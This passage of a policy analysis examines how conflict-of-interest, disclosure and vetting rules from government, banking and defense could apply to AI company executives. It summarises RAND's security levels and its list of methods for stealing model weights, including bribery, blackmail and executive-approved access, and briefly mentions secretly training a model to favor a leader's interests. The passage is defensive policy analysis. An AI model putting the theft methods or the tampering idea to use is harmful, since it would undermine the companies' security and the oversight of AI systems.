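- The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

Directors must know, among other things, what part the executive played in initiating and negotiating the deal. Altman could therefore propose a Helion investment and argue for it, as long as the directors knew about his stake and his role and then approved the deal. Section 208 would forbid an official from making such a proposal.

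Delaware's approach differs because young companies often find suppliers and partners through their founders' other investments, and a ban could deprive shareholders of good deals. An executive who backed a fusion company early may also know more about fusion than anyone else at the company. But Delaware's approach depends on finding directors with no stake of their own. According to ArcaMax, campaigners pointed out that director Adam D'Angelo was listed, along with Altman and Brockman, as an investor in Cerebras, a chip company that supplies OpenAI. D'Angelo would be a poor choice to review a Cerebras deal if his stake was large enough to matter to him.

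SEC rules also require a company that sells shares to the public to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, executive, major shareholder or a close relative of one has a material interest. The company must also describe how it reviews these transactions. A company's first prospectus covers about three years of them, so one issued in 2027 would go back to 2024 and could include both the Reddit deal and the first Helion agreement.

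OpenAI filed for a public offering in June 2026 (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*), but Altman has ruled out a listing this year, so the SEC's rules may not lead to any disclosures for some time. Those rules also protect investors, which is why the attorneys general wrote about state pension funds. The funds would become "forced buyers" once fund managers added OpenAI to pooled investments, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026).

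### Do the public rules work?

An official who files a disclosure form more than 30 days late owes only $200, which the agency can waive, but lying on the form is a crime.

Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. OGE's annual surveys usually list about a dozen cases or fewer for all the federal conflict-of-interest laws. Some involve senior officials. Lester Crawford, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, pleaded guilty in 2006 to charges that he had kept shares in companies the agency regulated and had filed false reports about them. He received probation and a fine of about $90,000. The small number of cases could mean that officials mostly obey the law or that prosecutors mostly don't look for violations. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal found more than 2,600 officials who had reported owning or trading shares that their own agencies' decisions could affect, a count that was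 possible only because they had filed disclosure forms. Many of them may have broken no law, since an official can legally own a share if he or she stays out of matters that affect it.

Research on disclosure is mixed. *Disclosure by Politicians* (Djankov and colleagues, 2010) compared rules for legislators in 175 countries. Countries that made disclosures public tended to have less corruption, but disclosure only to parliament was not linked to lower corruption. This is only a correlation, since less corrupt countries may be more willing to publish. It is still a reason not to rely on what Altman told his board in private.

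Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. They asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. A board may make the same mistake when a chief executive recommends a deal with a company and discloses owning a third of it.

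David Sacks, a venture capitalist with AI investments, came under the federal rules in 2025 when he became President Trump's part-time adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He and his firm sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings, and he gave up many of his AI investments. The White House counsel then gave him waivers under section 208 for what remained. OGE's regulations let the person granting a waiver compare an asset with the official's total wealth, so a stake worth millions can count as insubstantial if the official is wealthy enough.

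The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had at least 449 investments in companies with ties to AI, and that the public documents did not show how much they were worth. Sacks denied that he was profiting from his post, and his spokeswoman said he had followed the rules. The law made him sell a great deal and produced documents that reporters could examine. But a lawyer who worked for the same president as Sacks decided whether he could keep the rest. A board chairman who owes his position to a popular chief executive would be in a similar position when deciding which investments that executive could keep.

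### Which parts could transfer

AI companies can't simply copy Section 208, because it treats an official's stake as a problem to remove, while investors usually want a founder to own a lot of the company so that he gains only when they do. If the rule covered shares in the company itself, Brockman, who disclosed an OpenAI stake of nearly $30 billion, could take part in almost no important decision.

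But exempting those shares would exempt the conflict that matters most for safety. A chief executive deciding whether to delay a dangerous model may lose far more on his own company's stock than he could gain from a power contract. Altman is unusual because he holds no direct equity in OpenAI. The attorneys general count that against him, since it gives him less reason to care how the company performs. Someone mainly worried about reckless releases might find it reassuring. Dina (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that Altman now calls holding no equity a mistake that destroyed trust.

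The rules also don't cover motives other than money. In the same interview, Altman was asked if he does the job for power, and he said that "would be closer to true". Years earlier, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had asked him in writing how AGI fitted with his political goals, and Altman testified that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. Form 278e covers none of this. The form can expose lies about money, but not the alleged lies about safety testing described in the New Yorker investigation.

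The president and vice president are exempt from section 208. The usual defense of the president's exemption is that nobody else can exercise the president's constitutional powers, so a recusal could leave a decision unmade. That defense doesn't apply to AI founders, because a board can handle a supply contract without them.

The most useful rule to borrow is the one about when recusal begins. An AI company could require executives who partly own another company to stay out of any deal with it from the moment the deal is first suggested, and to give the board any information it needs from them in writing. This would stop them from pressing for the deal, though employees could still guess what they want.

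Financial disclosure rules could apply to AI chief executives with a narrower scope. The rules would focus on large stakes in suppliers, customers and competitors, which the public has a better claim to know about than an executive's savings account. Executives would report the value of these stakes in bands that go well above $50 million, and would report new purchases promptly.

Both rules need a reviewer who doesn't depend on the executive. OpenAI created an audit committee after Altman's return to review such conflicts but gave no details of its work, according to the press report that the House committee cited. Publishing the audit committee's decisions, including any permission for an executive to take part despite a stake, would let outsiders see whether it ever refuses permission.

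## What vetting has been proposed for AI companies, and would it cover executives?

The most detailed plans for vetting people at AI companies come from security researchers who want to prevent theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the nonprofit research organization RAND, recommends how many people should have access to a company's model weights and how closely to screen those people.

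### Guarding model weights

The RAND team interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. Five of them rely on recruiting or pressuring people: bribing employees, blackmailing them, training an agent to apply for a job, gaining financial or legal leverage over the company, and winning the cooperation of its leaders. The experts estimated that a capable criminal group would have a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting closer to the weights through bribery at an average technology company with basic security.

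Screening for loyalty can't remove the risk that an honest employee will unknowingly help a foreign state, because a spy can pretend to be someone else. For example, if an employee thinks AI is advancing too fast, the spy can claim to be trying to slow it down.

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules for people |
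|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs with up to $1,000 | Access based on a person's role; a log of access; basic security training |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals with up to $10,000 | Access for relevant employees only; records of all sensitive actions; fake phishing attacks as drills |
| SL3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million; insiders | Background checks for all staff; repeated screening and limits on numbers for those with access |
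| SL4 | Most state operations, with up to $10 million | Screening modeled on the nuclear weapons program; integrity tests; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states, with up to $1 billion | Nobody alone with the system; physical protection for senior officials |

RAND's proposed background checks begin at SL3. The company would check every employee and, every six months, screen those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Nuclear plants repeat their criminal and credit checks far less often. But RAND doesn't say what should disqualify someone or how they could appeal, so each company would have to decide.

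SL3 also limits how many people can have each kind of access to the weights. At most 100 people could run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts its output, at most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Under one version of the output limit, a researcher could take out one gigabyte a month, so copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 80 years. A thief might need only part of a model or a compressed version, so RAND advises setting the limits with a wide margin.

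The company would monitor use of the weights through automated alerts and manual checks of a sample. It would also train employees to report suspicious behavior by colleagues, much as nuclear plants do. RAND cites a Defense Department study that examined cases of convicted employees who took sensitive material. In almost 40 percent of those cases, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

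At SL4, people with direct access to the model weights would go through a program comparable to the military's personnel reliability program, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible. The company would also occasionally test employees' integrity. RAND says it is unclear how well such tests predict misconduct, though some seem to deter it.

Two SL4 measures could apply to a company's leaders. The first would give employees instructions for reporting outside the company, such as to the FBI, when they suspect illegitimate access involving a senior official. The second would require the company to vet "investors and other positions of influence". A chief executive holds a position of influence, but RAND explains the measure only as a way to stop investors from pressing the company to weaken its security. RAND suggests using federal guidelines on foreign ownership to decide which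 roles to vet.

RAND gives no total cost for any level, but it says an SL3 security team needs at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger, and an SL4 team needs about 100. The SL4 team could also veto product decisions. SL5 was not achievable in 2024, would take years to build and would probably need help from the national security community.

The experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but not on the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to a few dozen people. RAND says the levels are a guide, not a compliance standard.

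### Protecting what people know

Output limits don't protect ideas, because a researcher can give away a valuable training technique in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), which RAND published on July 20, 2026, extends RAND's approach to this kind of knowledge. It covers 44 methods of attack. The six new ones include drawing secrets out of people in conversation, exploiting former employees and reading over someone's shoulder.

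The main defense is to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people know everything. At the second of the five levels, managers share sensitive research only with those who need it. The third level adds formal compartments, screening of new hires in relevant roles, and software that flags unusual behavior.

The fourth level intrudes much further into private life. Employees with access to the most sensitive knowledge would report any relationship that could expose them to pressure. They would need approval for foreign travel, and the company could analyze their movements, meetings and communications for signs of risk. They could work remotely only from approved fixed locations. At the fifth level, remote work on the protected research would end, staff might have to live on site, and only people cleared by a single national government would have access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues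 think companies might need government help to reach the top two levels. They leave each company to decide whether its secrets justify these measures.

These rules would be very hard to apply to a chief executive, who travels to meet investors and governments and needs to know about work in many compartments to run the company. At the fifth level, people in the most sensitive compartments couldn't work across several of them. A strict American version could also shut Demis Hassabis, who is British, out of the most sensitive research at the company he runs. If a company exempted its chief executive, it would place the fewest restrictions on the person who knows the most about its work.

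### What companies and states require now

In May 2025, Anthropic announced it was using more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights. These included two-party authorization, which prevents anyone from accessing the weights without another person's approval. In a report on the same measures, Anthropic described limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

Anthropic designed these controls mainly to stop non-state attackers. Its safety policy at the time covered theft by some employees but excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. That definition would presumably include its senior leaders.

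Anthropic has since taken a broader view of insiders. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recommendation is to protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, with RAND's SL4 as the reference point. This is a rare acknowledgment by a frontier AI company that its own leader could be the threat. But a recommendation is weaker than a commitment, and outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic does. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new roadmap and risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

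Less is public about how other companies screen staff. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI and Google were vetting staff more strictly because of concerns about Chinese espionage. In July 2025, it reported that OpenAI had restricted sensitive projects to small groups and installed fingerprint scanners at some rooms.

State laws regulate the company instead of its leaders. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to detail how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the company pays the fine, which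 can reach $1 million. The law does not require any test of an executive's honesty, health or finances.

SB 53's whistleblower rules come closest to dealing with an untrustworthy leader. Large developers must let certain safety staff report serious dangers anonymously and must brief officers and directors on those reports every quarter, though they don't have to brief any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. Anthropic has argued that the law should explicitly forbid companies from lying about following their safety frameworks or punishing employees who report violations.

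New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also place their main duties on companies. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company made exceptions to its access rules for executives, but that would be useful only if the rules covered executives.

### When the executive is the threat

Nearly all these measures treat the company as the potential victim. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies, defines the security of model weights as preventing access by "unauthorized actors", but a chief executive is usually authorized or can get someone to grant authorization.

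One of RAND's 38 methods of attack is "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of a company's executives knowingly help an outsider, perhaps secretly and for money. The experts estimated that criminal groups would have a 20 to 40 percent chance of success with this method, and the most capable states more than 80 percent. Background checks on engineers would not stop executives from arranging this access through official channels.

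Limits on access could still bind executives if nobody had the power to override them. At SL3, RAND would require several people to approve each full copy of the weights. It also warns that nobody should be able to bypass the similar rule for changes to sensitive code. A company could enforce such a rule by splitting a cryptographic key among several people, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for the most sensitive operations. If five people held parts of the key and any three could unlock the weights, a chief executive with one part would need two colleagues to agree.

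He could get around this by firing colleagues who refused and giving their parts to people who would agree. The board would therefore have to choose the keyholders and protect them from dismissal, as Caputo proposed for OpenAI's safety advisers. The company would also have to give up any emergency override. RAND accepts this for encryption keys at SL5, even though a company that lost its key would lose the data forever.

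Even an unbreakable rule about copying models would leave an executive with a lot of power. He could use a model for his own purposes without taking it out of the building, tell the board that it had passed a test that was never run, or have engineers secretly train it to favor his interests. Protecting models from tampering is a separate problem from preventing copying, and RAND's 2024 report mostly doesn't cover it. A two-person rule would also fail if the second person was loyal to the executive.

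### Rules that already reach private executives

Defense contractors, banks and brokerages already have to put some of their leaders through personal checks.

Under 32 CFR Part 117, a defense contractor that needs classified information must obtain a facility clearance. Its senior management official, usually the chief executive, must hold a personal clearance at the same level. The government investigates the official and decides whether to grant the clearance, considering foreign ties, finances, drug use and honesty, among other things. If the official is denied a clearance, the company must replace them in that role or lose its facility clearance and its classified work. The official can respond to the government's concerns and request a hearing before an administrative judge.

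Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, holds a security clearance because he runs SpaceX. He smoked marijuana on a podcast in 2018. He says he then agreed to three years of random drug tests at NASA's request, and that the tests found nothing. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that at least three federal reviews were examining whether he and SpaceX had broken rules that require them to report matters such as his foreign travel. He continued to run SpaceX. The government relies heavily on the company to launch its satellites, which makes it difficult to enforce the rules against him.

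The contractor rules have a large gap for AI companies because they protect classified information, and the weights of a commercial model normally aren't classified. A company can also put its classified work in a subsidiary and formally exclude the parent company and its executives from that work.

A bank in the United Kingdom can't appoint a chief executive until regulators approve the candidate as "fit and proper". The bank first assesses the candidate itself. For large banks, the Prudential Regulation Authority then decides, with the consent of the Financial Conduct Authority. They consider honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. A rejected candidate can't take the job but can appeal to an independent tribunal. The bank must reassess senior managers every year, and regulators can fine them or ban them from the industry.

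Jes Staley, who became chief executive of Barclays in 2015, passed this kind of assessment. In 2018 regulators fined him about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower but let him keep his job. The FCA later found that he had recklessly approved a letter that misled it about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior financial jobs and reduced a £1.8 million fine to £1.1 million.

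The first approval evidently didn't predict Staley's later conduct. The FCA's continuing power to punish him was more useful. That power also covered more than the nuclear rule on deliberate misconduct, because the FCA had to show only recklessness. Under a similar AI rule, an executive could lose his job for telling the board that a product didn't need safety testing without bothering to check.

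FINRA requires people who sell securities at American brokerages, and executives who actively manage that business, to register. They submit fingerprints, disclose their past and usually pass exams. Federal law lists what disqualifies a person, including any felony conviction in the past ten years and certain regulatory bans. A disqualified person has to leave unless FINRA grants the firm's request to let them work under special supervision. The SEC can review a refusal.

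A fixed list is more predictable than the British test and harder for officials to abuse. But it would miss most of what worries people about AI leaders. The allegations that Altman misled colleagues haven't led to a conviction or a regulatory ban, so a FINRA-style list wouldn't disqualify him.

### Privacy, bias and political abuse

Vetting creates files that are valuable to spies. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. Files on the debts, affairs and medical histories of a few hundred AI researchers would be an obvious target, and could help a foreign state blackmail the people vetting was supposed to protect.

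Much of the burden of vetting would fall on foreign-born researchers, because investigators look for relatives and contacts abroad, which immigrants are bound to have. In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative to find economic spies. It charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor born in China, over his alleged ties to Chinese institutions, then dropped the case in January 2022 and ended the initiative a month later. Critics had accused the department of treating scientists of Chinese origin as suspects.

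Losing many of these people would seriously hurt AI companies. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38 percent of top AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Exclusion can also backfire badly, as it did with the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, and left for China in 1955, where he led its missile program.

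These objections are strongest against vetting whole companies. They apply less to chief executives, who are few, well paid and already public figures. An executive with foreign relatives could keep his job under a rule that focused on honesty and conflicts of interest.

Vetting executives, however, carries a greater risk of political abuse than vetting other employees, because it would give officials leverage over the whole company. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims that the 2020 election was rigged. Trump also suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs was an executive. Krebs resigned a week later, saying he wanted to fight the order without involving the company.

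Appeals don't always protect people in time. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, lost his security clearance after a hearing in 1954. The Energy Department vacated that decision only in 2022, decades after his death. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that courts should generally defer to the executive branch on who receives a clearance. An AI executive would be better protected under a system like Britain's, where a tribunal outside the regulator can examine the evidence and overturn a ban.
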